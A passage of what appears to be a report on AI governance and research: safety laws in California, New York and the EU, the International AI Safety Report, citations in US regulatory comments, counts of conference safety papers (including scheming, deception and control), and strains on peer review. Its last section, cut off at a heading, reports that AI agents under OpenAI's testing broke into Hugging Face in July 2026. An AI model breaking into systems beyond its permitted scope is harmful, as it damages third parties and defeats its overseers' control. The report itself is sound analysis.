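| Incident reports | Long-standing duties in aviation and medicine | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

Safety frameworks are the clearest case of lawmakers copying companies. Several companies already had one by May 2024, when 16 companies promised governments at a summit in Seoul that they would publish theirs. SB 53 uses a similar name, "frontier AI framework". The preprint that recommended such frameworks came earlier, but company employees wrote much of it.

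SB 53 sets a lower threshold for severe harm than the preprint, which gave tens of thousands of deaths as an example. The law covers risks that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The EU code instead names four kinds of risk that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The first three also appear, in various forms, in company frameworks. OpenAI, one of the largest developers, had removed persuasion from its framework's categories in April 2025, three months before the code came out, so the code requires more on manipulation than OpenAI had chosen to do.

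The clearest trace of an academic paper is in the duty to report on new models. SB 53 lets a developer include the required information in a longer document, "including a system card or model card". The term "system card" comes from companies, and "model card" comes from "Model Cards for Model Reporting", by Mitchell and her colleagues. But SB 53 leaves out most of what the paper proposed for the card, such as results for each group of people.

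The idea of incident reporting came from other industries rather than from AI companies or machine-learning research. The California working group pointed out that such reports had revealed dangers in those industries that nobody predicted. The group also favoured a safe harbour for outside researchers, like the one Shayne Longpre and his colleagues had proposed, but SB 53 does not include one.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Before signing it, Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it much closer to California's SB 53. The final act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. It drew mainly on California's law, so research influenced it mostly indirectly, through that law.

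Under SB 53, developers still choose the thresholds and safeguards in their frameworks, but they break the law if they fail to publish them, misrepresent them or do not follow them. A developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version within 30 days and explains the change, so SB 53 would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause. The law does make it riskier to ignore a commitment that is still in force, because California can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

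The EU can impose larger penalties, up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026, so the AI Office had to rely on companies' cooperation for the first year. It is too early to judge whether the code has made any model safer, because the Commission has had enforcement powers for only a few months. Judging is also harder because companies give their frameworks and model reports to the AI Office and have to publish just summaries, and only where necessary.

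### The International AI Safety Report

Officials seldom have time to read hundreds of papers, and no single journal covers the whole subject. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park therefore asked for a shared summary of the evidence. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), came out in February. The report describes what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how people might manage them, but does not recommend policies.

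Thirty-three people wrote the text under Bengio. Fourteen listed a university affiliation, and none listed a company that builds leading models. The others came mainly from research institutes, think tanks and non-profits, including the evaluator Apollo Research. Specialists read the early drafts. A full draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, to a group of senior researchers, and to about 30 civil-society organisations and 18 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The label "civil society" is applied loosely in places, since it covers NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.

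This process resembles peer review but gives the reviewers less power. No company or country on the panel could reject the report. The writers considered all comments and decided which to accept, and Bengio had final responsibility. Britain's AI Security Institute provided part of the secretariat, and the British government published the result. John McDermid of the University of York, who had co-written the 1995 workshop paper on safety cases, was one of the senior advisers.

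Bengio and colleagues drew on scientific, technical and economic evidence from before December 2025, apart from a few later items. Their judgement that existing systems lacked the abilities to escape human control therefore did not cover any model released in 2026. The evidence included laboratory experiments, theoretical work and modelling as well as observed harms, and they graded it in words. They described the evidence on AI-generated media and cybersecurity weaknesses as robust, and said that evidence on risks from future abilities depended more on laboratory studies and theory.

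They also named the "evidence dilemma", the problem that makes such a summary necessary. If governments act before good evidence exists, they may lock in rules that do not work. If they wait, the harm may happen before they act. Peer review can make this worse because it delays evidence, and companies may have replaced the models studied by the time it is published.

The report's reference list marks a source with an asterisk as "industry-affiliated" if a for-profit AI company published it or more than half of its authors worked for one. Of the first 247 references, which support the chapter on how the models work and what they can do, 82 (a third) have an asterisk. But 31 of the 82 appear in a table of example AI systems, where company documents are unavoidable. Without that table, the share is 51 of 208, or about a quarter. The share may well differ in the chapters on risks, where companies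 publish less of the research.

The asterisks also miss peer-reviewed company papers. All 82 marked items are cited as preprints, company reports or web pages, not as journal articles or conference papers. The list includes OpenAI's InstructGPT paper and Google's paper on chain-of-thought prompting, which both appeared at NeurIPS and fit the definition, but neither has an asterisk. Other items are marked by mistake. OpenScholar, a system for summarising scientific papers, has an asterisk even though it came mainly from the University of Washington and a non-profit institute. A reader who relies on the asterisks will therefore underestimate how much of this research companies produced, particularly the part that passed peer review.

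The same references show that the writers depended little on peer review. Roughly 100 of the 247 are listed as preprints and about 70 as journal articles or conference papers. The rest are mostly company documents, data pages and reports by think tanks and public bodies. The real difference is somewhat smaller, because conferences later accepted some of the papers listed as preprints. Even so, the main check on many of this chapter's sources was the judgement of the report's own writers and reviewers.

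Those writers also contribute to the research. Stephen Casper of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for example, co-wrote at least four of the papers in the same stretch of references. Gal and Irving also co-wrote one of these, on removing dangerous knowledge from a model's training data. Such overlap is normal when a field's leading specialists review its evidence, but officials should not treat agreement among the panel, the government institutes and the cited papers as independent confirmation.

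### What people cite to American regulators

American agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, invite comments and consider them before they issue the final version. They also ask for comments when they are only collecting information. Anyone can respond, so the comments show what evidence different groups chose to give officials.

For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington searched the US government's official journal for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "frontier model". The search produced 208 results. They kept 40 dockets (the files for individual proposals or requests) from ten agencies, choosing those that were closely related to AI and had led to some government response, such as guidance or a report.

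The dockets had received 13,698 comments. The researchers dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, along with near-identical copies from mass campaigns and files with no usable text, which left 2,664. An appendix table lists only 26 dockets for these comments, so some of the 40 may have contributed none. A language model then extracted the citations. In a test on comments marked by hand, it found between 81 and 90 per cent of the citing sentences, links and references, and about a fifth of what it returned was wrong. The researchers used rules, databases and a second language model to sort the sources into research articles, legal texts, government documents and websites, and checked samples by hand.

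The researchers found 26,540 citations. More than half were to websites, a fifth to research articles, nearly a fifth to government documents and 6 per cent to legal texts. Longer comments contain more citations, so the researchers used a statistical model to compare groups at equal length. The model also adjusted for differences between dockets and for organisations that commented many times. The table gives each group's citation rate as a multiple of the rate for businesses.

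| Commenter | All citations | Research articles |
|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.40 | 7.84 |
| Civil society | 2.32 | 3.47 |
| Government bodies | 2.15 | 5.56 |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.67 | 1.15 |
| Businesses | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Individuals | 0.62 | 0.61 |

A business comment of typical length had about four citations, so a university comment of the same length would have nearly ten. The figures for research articles come from the paper's regression coefficients. Its text also gives 7.84 for universities, but one of its charts gives 8.16, a small difference given the margin of error of about 4.6 to 14.6. The figure for trade associations is not reliably different from the one for businesses.

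Businesses cited about six websites for every research article. This comparison may be unfair to them, because the websites include company blogs and technical reports. A developer that cites its own tests of a new model might be offering evidence that no university has. Tran and colleagues would count much of that evidence as websites, and they acknowledge that they do not know what the websites contain. They also left out attachments after the first, some of which were research papers. Even so, businesses could have cited other people's research as easily as universities did, and mostly chose not to.

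Trade associations cited legal texts more than three times as often as businesses did, and government documents more than twice as often. Tran and colleagues see this as a division of labour, in which firms describe their experience and their associations argue about the law. That would make sense, since an association can employ specialists whose work serves all its members.

### Preprints and commenters' own research

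Tran and colleagues also checked whether each research article had passed peer review when it was cited. Preprints made up 1,867 of 4,451 research citations, or 41.9 per cent. The share ranged from 26.4 per cent for trade associations to 51.0 per cent for civil society, but the differences disappeared after the researchers allowed for comment length and repeated comments by the same organisation. All kinds of commenters evidently consider preprints acceptable in government submissions.

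The comments cited 921 different preprints, of which 401 (43.5 per cent) later appeared in a peer-reviewed venue. Many of the preprints were recent, so more may follow. An older study found a rate of up to 66 per cent for computer science. Officials who waited for peer review would still have had to do without two-fifths of the research that commenters sent them.

More than half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, and 38 commenters made 54.8 per cent of these self-citations. Thirteen of the 38 were civil-society organisations, ten were businesses, nine were universities and six were trade associations or coalitions. When only research articles are counted, universities cited themselves most.

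| Commenter | Research works cited | Own work | Share of own work that was preprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 1,146 | 462 (40.3%) | 38.5% |
| Civil society | 1,302 | 179 (13.7%) | 48.6% |
| Businesses | 748 | 117 (15.6%) | 64.1% |

Tran and colleagues found that when businesses cited their own research, nearly two-thirds of it had not passed peer review. This result involves only 117 works, and the researchers call it a direction for further study. It is still better supported than their statement that businesses cite their own research most often, since their numbers show that universities do. The preprint result fits the way AI companies publish, because their researchers often release a preprint and move on to other work, while academics need conference acceptances for their careers.

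Citing a paper to an agency does not mean the agency uses it. Tran and colleagues could not test whether agencies used the papers, because many of the dockets had not led to a regulation. They cite a 2026 study by Alexander Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that in about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it did not change the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they went on to reject, especially those from well-resourced groups. According to Love, agencies do this to protect themselves in court, where they may have to prove they considered the objections.

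An agency's final rule may therefore mention a university's comment even if the research in it had no effect. But a third of the citations did come with a change. A survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency also found that they valued comments with data and technical recommendations, so evidence may matter more than one would judge from the citations.

### A misleading comparison

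Tran and colleagues report that their figure of 41.9 per cent is almost identical to a result by Simon Suh and Daniene Byrne, who found that citations of preprints in "AI policy documents" rose from 5 per cent in 2015 to 40 per cent in 2024. Suh and Byrne's result is almost certainly not evidence about governments, although the term "policy documents" suggests otherwise.

In an earlier paper from the same project, *The Shift Towards Preprints in AI Policy Research*, Suh, Bang and Han (2025) explain how the count worked. They searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for papers containing the keywords "AI" and "policy", then counted those that cited at least one arXiv preprint. They state that they did not examine official policy documents or government publications. The share of papers citing a preprint rose from 4.84 per cent in 2015 to 38.43 per cent in 2024 in Europe,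 and from 2.78 to 37.78 per cent in the United States, after a peak there of just over 50 per cent in 2023.

The two percentages, 41.9 and 40, also measure different things, so their similarity is a coincidence. Suppose ten academic papers have 50 references each, and four of them cite one preprint each. The preprint rate is 40 per cent by the method of Suh and colleagues, because four of the ten papers cite a preprint, but 0.8 per cent by the method of Tran and colleagues, because only 4 of the 500 references are preprints.

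The keyword search would also find papers that have nothing to do with government, because "policy" is a technical term in reinforcement learning. Such papers cite arXiv heavily. The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the European share in 2024, with 48.1 per cent in the text and 38.43 per cent in the table.

Academic publishing in general is a fairer comparison. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) found that nearly one in five articles in long-established journals cited at least one preprint in 2021, the peak year. For the papers on "AI" and "policy", the share that year was 31 per cent in Europe and 44 per cent in the United States. Academics who write about AI policy seem to use preprints more than other academics, though the technical papers probably exaggerate the difference. These counts don't measure how often governments cite preprints in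 their own documents.

### Industry capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies gain enough influence over their regulator to shape the rules in their favour. AI seems especially exposed to it because AI companies own the most capable models and employ many of the people who understand them. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner described a version called information capture, in which companies submit so much technical material that officials and other groups cannot keep up.

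The comments do not show information capture, in which companies overwhelm regulators with research. Businesses cited less of every kind of evidence than universities or civil society did, and only individuals cited less. Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone give little support to the theory.

The word "alone" is important because a company that can meet officials in private, testify to legislators and fund researchers has less need to write a well-referenced comment. A famous developer may also expect officials to believe it without references. Several older studies of American rule-making found that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, had disproportionate influence on final rules. Because the comments are public, companies also have a reason to make their more self-interested arguments elsewhere.

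Tran and colleagues go further than their evidence when they interpret the groups' motives. They use two roles described by the political scientist Roger Pielke, the "honest broker", who widens the range of options open to policymakers, and the "issue advocate", who argues for one of them. They regard civil-society organisations as honest brokers because these groups cite many kinds of source, and businesses as issue advocates because they cite few. But the researchers did not record which policies anyone supported, so they can't rule out that a campaign group cited many kinds of source to argue for a single law, or that a company set out several options while citing few.

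Their claim that the risk may come more from particular organisations than from industry as a whole is better supported. The 38 commenters who repeatedly cited their own work included universities and campaign groups. An official who reads several comments by one organisation, all based on its own reports, may get the impression of a large body of evidence.

They also point out that companies often call for "evidence-based" policy while supplying little evidence themselves, and suggest that such calls may be a way to delay regulation. Low citation rates cannot prove that motive. But the burden of proof still matters, because a developer decides who may test its model and what they may publish. If legislators wait for published proof that the model is dangerous, the developer can influence how long they wait.

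California and the EU both took the companies' safety frameworks as the starting point for their laws. This was partly sensible, since no other detailed rules existed and developers already knew how to follow these. The worry is that the companies had therefore chosen the format before legislators began. The academics who drafted the EU code kept that format but added duties that most developers had avoided, including outside evaluation. California did not require outside evaluation in SB 53, after companies had lobbied hard against SB 1047, which would have made audits compulsory.

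## Who writes safety papers and what peer review adds, 2019 to 2026

People who comment on proposed American rules cite preprints almost as readily as peer-reviewed papers. How much this matters depends on who writes safety research and how much checking a conference or journal adds. Before 2024, the main machine-learning conferences published very little on the safety of advanced AI. In 2026, about one in twelve papers accepted at ICLR and ICML were on this subject.

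### Safety papers at three conferences

A count published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers that ICLR and ICML accepted from 2019 to 2026 and NeurIPS accepted from 2019 to 2025. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. The safety class, which was for work on the most capable models and on systems that pursue unintended goals, contained 2,328 papers, or 4.2 per cent.

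| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 26 | 3,669 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

The share nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The most likely reason is that researchers wrote most of the 2024 papers after the release of ChatGPT, which gave people outside the companies a capable chatbot to study.

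The definition also affects the trend. A paper on fooling image classifiers could be classed as reliability, and one like *Gender Shades* would count as ethics. *The state of global AI safety research*, by ETO, a research group at Georgetown University, used a broader definition that included work on fairness, explanation and poisoned training data. It estimated that about 30,000 safety articles appeared between 2017 and 2022, or 2 per cent of all AI research. The conference count has only 114 safety papers for 2019 to 2022, or 0.7 per cent.

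The language model also gave each safety paper one of 17 topics. The table lists the six largest and some of the small ones.

| Topic | What researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 657 |
| Alignment training | Train models to pursue the intended goals | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models resist altered inputs | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its faults | 286 |
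| Safeguards | Block harmful requests and answers | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Supervise work that people cannot fully check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test for abilities that would enable severe harm | 55 |
| Scheming and deception | Study models that secretly work against their users | 34 |
| Control | Prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it | 9 |
| Model organisms | Give a model a fault on purpose, in order to study it | 5 |
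| Biological risk | Study whether models help people make biological weapons | 3 |

Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Company safety frameworks depend on dangerous-capability evaluations, but the three conferences published only 55 papers on these evaluations in eight years.

The method exaggerates how rare the small topics are, because it assigns each paper only one topic. If researchers train a deceptive model and then study its internals, their paper might count only as interpretability. There are also good reasons for the shortage. Companies report their capability tests in system cards, and a detailed test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may be too dangerous to publish. The count also leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where much of this research appears.

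Most of the growth came from people outside the established safety groups. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a confirmed link to an organisation or funder known for safety work. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available had such a link. Over the whole period, Google DeepMind appeared on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, so these three companies contributed to at most about a tenth of the total.

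### Citations and co-authors

Companies look much more important when researchers count citations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. It divided each paper and its citations among the authors' institutions, so if two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got half of both. The table covers all research on generative AI, not only safety.

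| | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| All five companies | 1,527 | 119,845 | 78 |
| All six universities | 3,578 | 78,858 | 22 |

In safety research alone, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations than any of the six universities. ETO found a similar pattern for 2017 to 2022, when American universities were among the largest producers of safety articles but Google had the most articles in the most-cited tenth.

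The data omit about 13,000 citations of OpenAI's InstructGPT paper. Including them would raise OpenAI's already high total by nearly three-quarters, so a single paper can change these rankings substantially. Many researchers probably cite the paper because they use its training method or compare their own model with OpenAI's, and such citations are weak evidence about safety practice. The comparison also leaves out every university outside the United States.

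Strauss and colleagues report a sample of 1,178 safety papers out of 9,439, but their table lists only 8,261 papers on generative AI. The difference is exactly 1,178, so they may have counted the safety papers twice.

Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words about risks in everyday use, such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These words appeared in 4 per cent of the company papers and 6 per cent of the university papers. They found 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation. A keyword search misses papers that use other words, but it should do so for both groups. Companies hold the records of how people use their products, and Strauss and colleagues argue that fear of lawsuits and competitors gives companies reasons not to publish what they find in those records.

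A study of co-authorship puts universities at the centre instead. For *What holds AI safety together?*, doctoral students in social science mapped who wrote with whom in 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, by 1,815 authors at 363 institutions. No institution had more papers than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but leading universities had the highest centrality. The measure gives an institution a high score if it has strong ties to others with high scores. When a paper has a authors from one institution and b from another, the strength of the tie is

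ln(1 + a × b)

A paper with five authors from each side creates a tie of ln 26, about 3.3. A paper with nine authors from one side and one from the other creates a tie of ln 10, about 2.3. A paper with ten authors from the same company creates no tie, however many people cite it.

Companies can dominate citations while universities are at the centre of the co-authorship network. Suppose a company's staff write ten papers on their own that receive 1,000 citations each, and a university's staff write ten papers, each with a different partner, that receive 20 citations each. The company has 10,000 citations and no ties, while the university has ten ties and at most 200 citations.

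Other evidence supports the finding that companies mostly write alone. Strauss and colleagues noticed surprisingly little co-authorship between their two groups. In *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, Maganur and Kejriwal (2026) examined AI preprints from 2021 to 2025 and found that, in every major subfield, academics and company researchers wrote together less often than they would if authors mixed at random.

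People who change jobs connect the two sides. In the network of 200 papers, fewer than a tenth of the authors had more than one affiliation, but they made up over 60 per cent of the top quarter when authors were ranked by how often they lay on the shortest path between two others. Most had changed jobs in mid-career. Christiano and Leike, who took ideas about human feedback from one employer to another, are typical.

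The choice of papers is the weakest part of the network study. The students picked them by hand, starting from landmark papers and checking their choice against four expert reading lists. One reader pointed out that MATS, a fellowship programme for new safety researchers, had contributed to about 185 papers. Fellows may also list their university while working under a mentor at a company, which would make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed they needed to check both points.

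### Who pays

Counting authors' employers misses some company influence, because companies also fund academics. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined the funding statements of 49,811 papers from ten AI conferences. The share that listed a company as a funder rose from 4 per cent in 2016 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022, about half of all papers listed a public or non-profit funder.

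By the study's measure, 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of those with other funding and 2 per cent of those with none. This doesn't show that the money caused the citations, because companies can choose to support researchers who are already successful. The method also misses salaries, so a paper written entirely by Google employees would count as unfunded if it acknowledged no funding. The figures are for AI research in general and exclude NeurIPS, which the database did not cover.

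The best figures on funding for safety papers come from the 2026 conference count, which also covered acknowledgements. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, was acknowledged in 120 papers, and the next most acknowledged philanthropic funder in ten. Philanthropic support for this research therefore depends heavily on one organisation's judgement, although most safety papers had no known link to any specialist funder.

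### Safety and ethics researchers

The researchers who audited face recognition and those who study deceptive models seldom write papers together. Roytburg and Miller measured this separation at twelve conferences from 2020 to 2025 in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to remove irrelevant results. Of the 6,442 papers left, 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 used only ethics terms and 609 used both.

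Among authors with at least two papers, they reported that 83.1 per cent of collaborations stayed within one group. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety researcher, and the equivalent figure for ethics researchers was 68.2 per cent. That works out to about 47 in every 100 collaborations between two safety researchers, 36 between two ethics researchers and 17 between one of each. If the same people had paired up at random, only about 51 in 100 would have stayed within a group.

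However, 51 per cent of the authors in this network had used both kinds of term. The three percentages are consistent only if Roytburg and Miller left these authors out or assigned each of them to one side. Either choice makes the field look more divided than it is. Keyword labels are also crude, since someone who writes about "transparency" and someone who writes about "interpretability" may be doing similar work.

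Even so, the separation is probably real, because it also appears in the papers themselves. About 5 per cent of them accounted for more than 85 per cent of the connections between the two literatures. Safety researchers tend to see a failure as the result of a badly specified goal, while ethics researchers tend to see it as the result of unfair institutions. A company that consults only one group may therefore overlook the risks that the other studies.

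### Peer review under strain

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. The conference recruited 20,518 reviewers for its main track in 2025, along with 1,663 area chairs, who weigh the reviews and recommend a decision, and 199 senior area chairs. There were about 13 papers for each area chair and, if each paper needs at least three reviews, more than three reviews for each reviewer.

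NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports that more of the area chairs were new and that some new topics had few qualified reviewers. Because some reviewers had colluded with authors or used fake accounts, the chairs relied less on reviewers' own choice of papers and more on matching software, which made other kinds of mismatch between reviewers and papers more likely. Some reviewers raised their scores just to end an argument with the authors, then stayed silent or critical in discussions with the area chair.

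The chairs believed their decisions still met the standard of earlier years. They pointed out that the acceptance rate, 24.5 per cent, had hardly changed and that most decisions matched the reviewers' scores. Neither fact shows the decisions were right, since a conference could accept a quarter of its submissions every year while choosing them less carefully each time.

NeurIPS tested its own consistency more directly in 2021, when it sent 882 submissions to two separate committees. They disagreed about 23 per cent of them. Each committee accepted a little under a quarter of the papers, and rejected about half of those the other accepted. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have led to disagreement on about 35 per cent, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by much. A similar experiment in 2014, when the conference was much smaller, found disagreement on 26 per cent.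 Growth up to 2021 therefore does not seem to have made decisions less consistent, but there is no comparable result for 2025, when the conference had more than twice as many submissions as in 2021.

Committees agreed more readily on which papers were very weak than on which good papers to accept. A rejection from NeurIPS is therefore poor evidence that a safety method is bad. Acceptance is better evidence that a method is good, but reviewers can still miss errors, as the 2018 re-test of defences against adversarial examples showed.

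Reviewers also overlook simple errors. In January 2026 GPTZero, a company that sells software for detecting AI-written text, reported that it had found at least 100 invented references in around 50 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, about 1 per cent of the papers it scanned. GPTZero had a commercial reason to look for them, but anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. NeurIPS replied, correctly, that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's results. But reviewers seldom look up references, and three or more people had read each of these papers without noticing the invented ones.

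### Four months of review and a seven-week lead

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines test results into a single index of how capable AI models are. Models spent a median of about seven weeks in first place on that index, according to its 2026 data insight on GPT-4's lead. The table compares this with the timetable NeurIPS (2026) gave its reviewers. The comparison assumes that a new model took first place on the day reviewing began and that each leading model stayed there for exactly seven weeks.

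| Date in 2026 | Stage | Weeks since reviewing began | New leaders since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 May | Reviewers begin | 0 | 0 |
| 22 July | Authors see the reviews | 8 | 1 |
| 24 September | Authors learn the decision | 17 | 2 |
| 6 December | The conference opens in Sydney | 27 | 3 |

The true delay is longer, because authors finished their experiments and submitted their papers before 29 May. A test of the best model available that spring would be presented at the conference after three other models had led the index.

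Journals can take even longer. The first Foundation Model Transparency Index came out as a preprint in October 2023. NeurIPS lists it among 88 journal papers for presentation at its 2026 conference, more than three years later. A second edition came out in May 2024, so readers who wanted current scores had long since stopped using the first.

### The case for reviewing anyway

Companies keep selling models after better ones come out, and hospitals and banks may use a model for years after testing it. A result about an older model still matters to them when the paper is published.

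Many papers also make claims that do not depend on a particular model. The guarantee for randomized smoothing, published in 2019, covers any classifier, including those built later. An error in such a proof could mislead people for years, so it is worth spending a few months checking it. For results that age quickly, authors can post a preprint on the day they finish. Readers then see the result before it is reviewed, and the delay in review does little harm unless people wait for acceptance before acting.

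The best argument for peer review is that authors do not choose their reviewers. METR and Apollo Research assess models under agreements that the developers negotiated. NeurIPS hides a submission from reviewers who worked at the same institution as one of its authors in the past three years, and a company that dislikes the verdict cannot end the arrangement or edit the reviews. In 2025, NeurIPS rejected some papers with high scores because area chairs found serious faults that reviewers had missed.

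This independence is useful only for work that someone submits. A company can keep an awkward result out of review, and the conference does not control when a model goes on sale. Review also rewards work that companies have little reason to fund, such as university research that finds faults in a company's product.

### Changing how reviewers work

Conferences have started to use AI models to cope with the volume of submissions. The Alignment Journal, which is new and surveyed such experiments while planning its own, describes a trial at the 2026 AAAI conference. All 22,977 papers that went to full review received one clearly labelled AI review, without a score or a recommendation. The reviews cost less than a dollar per paper and took less than a day.

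Respondents to a survey about the trial rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine measures, especially for finding technical errors. But 49.4 per cent said the AI had missed things that people would catch, and only 13.8 per cent said it had changed their evaluation. The AI was weak at judging whether a paper was new or important, and it gave too much attention to small points. The survey measured opinions, so it could not establish how many of the reported errors were real.

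ICLR had tried a more modest approach in 2025, using a model to check more than 20,000 human reviews for vague or rude comments and for complaints already addressed in the paper. Reviewers received the model's suggestions privately, and 27 per cent of those who received them revised their review. Evaluators who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one 89 per cent of the time. This approach leaves the decision to people and targets carelessness, which is easier to correct than a lack of expertise.

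In 2025, some NeurIPS authors complained that area chairs raised new objections after the authors' last chance to reply. The chairs answered that another round would add weeks. NeurIPS's *Refining the Review Cycle* (2026) announces a trial for that year in which area chairs write a first assessment before authors respond, so that authors know which points matter most.

The conference is stricter about AI writing in one of its smaller tracks, which is for papers that argue for a position. It requires these papers to be "substantially human-written" because it considers AI-written submissions an acute risk to peer review.

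### A journal that pays its reviewers

The Alignment Journal plans to improve reviewers' incentives by paying them roughly $500 to $2,000 per review. Its founders think that conference reviewers are rushed and weakly motivated, and that online forums give close attention only to the most popular work. One possible pay scale is $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review, with $100 more for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline. A reviewer who finished an excellent review of a 30-page paper in one week would earn (100 + 600) × 2 + 300 = $1,700.

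The reviewer could earn another $300 by writing a "reviewer abstract", a public summary that appears beside the authors' own. It describes the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work and who would benefit from reading it. Conferences mostly reduce weeks of expert work to acceptance or rejection, so this would preserve much of what reviewers learn. Authors who cannot accept the wording may withdraw the paper. By default the journal names the reviewers of accepted papers, but reviewers who recommend rejection stay anonymous, which makes them harder to hold to account.

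The founders tested both ideas at ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on alignment. They promised reviewers $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for the abstract, or about $850 a paper. The abstracts caused little conflict. The first reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to answer the authors afterwards, perhaps because their payment did not depend on it. When the founders reported these results, they had not yet paid anyone or asked the reviewers what they thought, so the trial is weak evidence on whether money improves reviews.

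They also list problems that payment could cause. Reviewers may dispute an editor's view of their work, editors may favour their friends, and many government employees cannot accept the money. Cost is another obstacle to copying the scheme. The founders consider about $3,000 a paper reasonable, which would come to nearly $65 million for the 21,575 submissions to NeurIPS in 2025.

The Alignment Journal began by inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. It has eight senior editors, and its advisers include Paul Christiano and Geoffrey Irving. A submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem or a precise conceptual argument. This is a sensible requirement, because such a claim is still worth reading after a year of review.

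The same rule excludes much of what companies do to decide whether a model is safe to release. The Alignment Journal normally declines, without review, tests of a model's capabilities or tendencies that lack a theoretical or conceptual advance. It also declines papers that only introduce a benchmark, and papers on attacks and defences that do not engage with theory. A well-run test of whether a new model can help someone build a weapon would probably not qualify. *Gender Shades* probably would not qualify either, because the journal is unlikely to take papers on ethics or the effects of AI on society. The 2018 re-test of defences might qualify, because the editors want refutations of published results.

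### Evaluation as a subject of its own

NeurIPS has made more room for the work that the journal turns away. In 2026 it renamed its Datasets and Benchmarks track Evaluations and Datasets and widened it to cover any method for supporting a claim about an AI system, including audits and red-teaming. Authors do not have to introduce a new model or beat an earlier result. They can repeat someone else's evaluation, show that a benchmark no longer separates good models from bad ones, or report that a test failed.

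This suits the problems that the AI Security Institute found in studies of scheming, because reviewers can spot a missing control condition without access to a model's weights. A better test design also stays useful for longer than any one model's score, and a company can apply it to its next release. But the track follows the same timetable as the rest of the conference, so its reviewers cannot check a particular model before release. Companies also do not have to submit their tests.

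Workshops are somewhat quicker. NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid workshop proposals for 2026, including ones on trustworthy evaluation, the safety of AI agents and the scientific basis of interpretability. It suggested a paper submission date of 29 August, about fifteen weeks before the workshops. Papers accepted by the conference now come with a plain-language summary of up to 150 words, which NeurIPS intends for readers outside research, including journalists and policymakers.

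The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) invites safety and ethics researchers to the same conference to address the division between them. Roytburg and Miller presented their study at its second meeting, in 2026, and the association that runs AAAI publishes the proceedings. Their data come from twelve other conferences, so the study cannot show whether IASEAI has led the two groups to write more papers together.

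## What changed company practice in 2026

The year's best-known AI incident happened in July 2026, when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a computer) broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. The agents ran mainly on a model that OpenAI had built for internal research and did not plan to release, so no conference could have reviewed it. OpenAI and Anthropic then paused some of their training and testing, and in the autumn both gave outside evaluators more access. Both companies published dated accounts, so outsiders can check what came before each change.

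### The July breach

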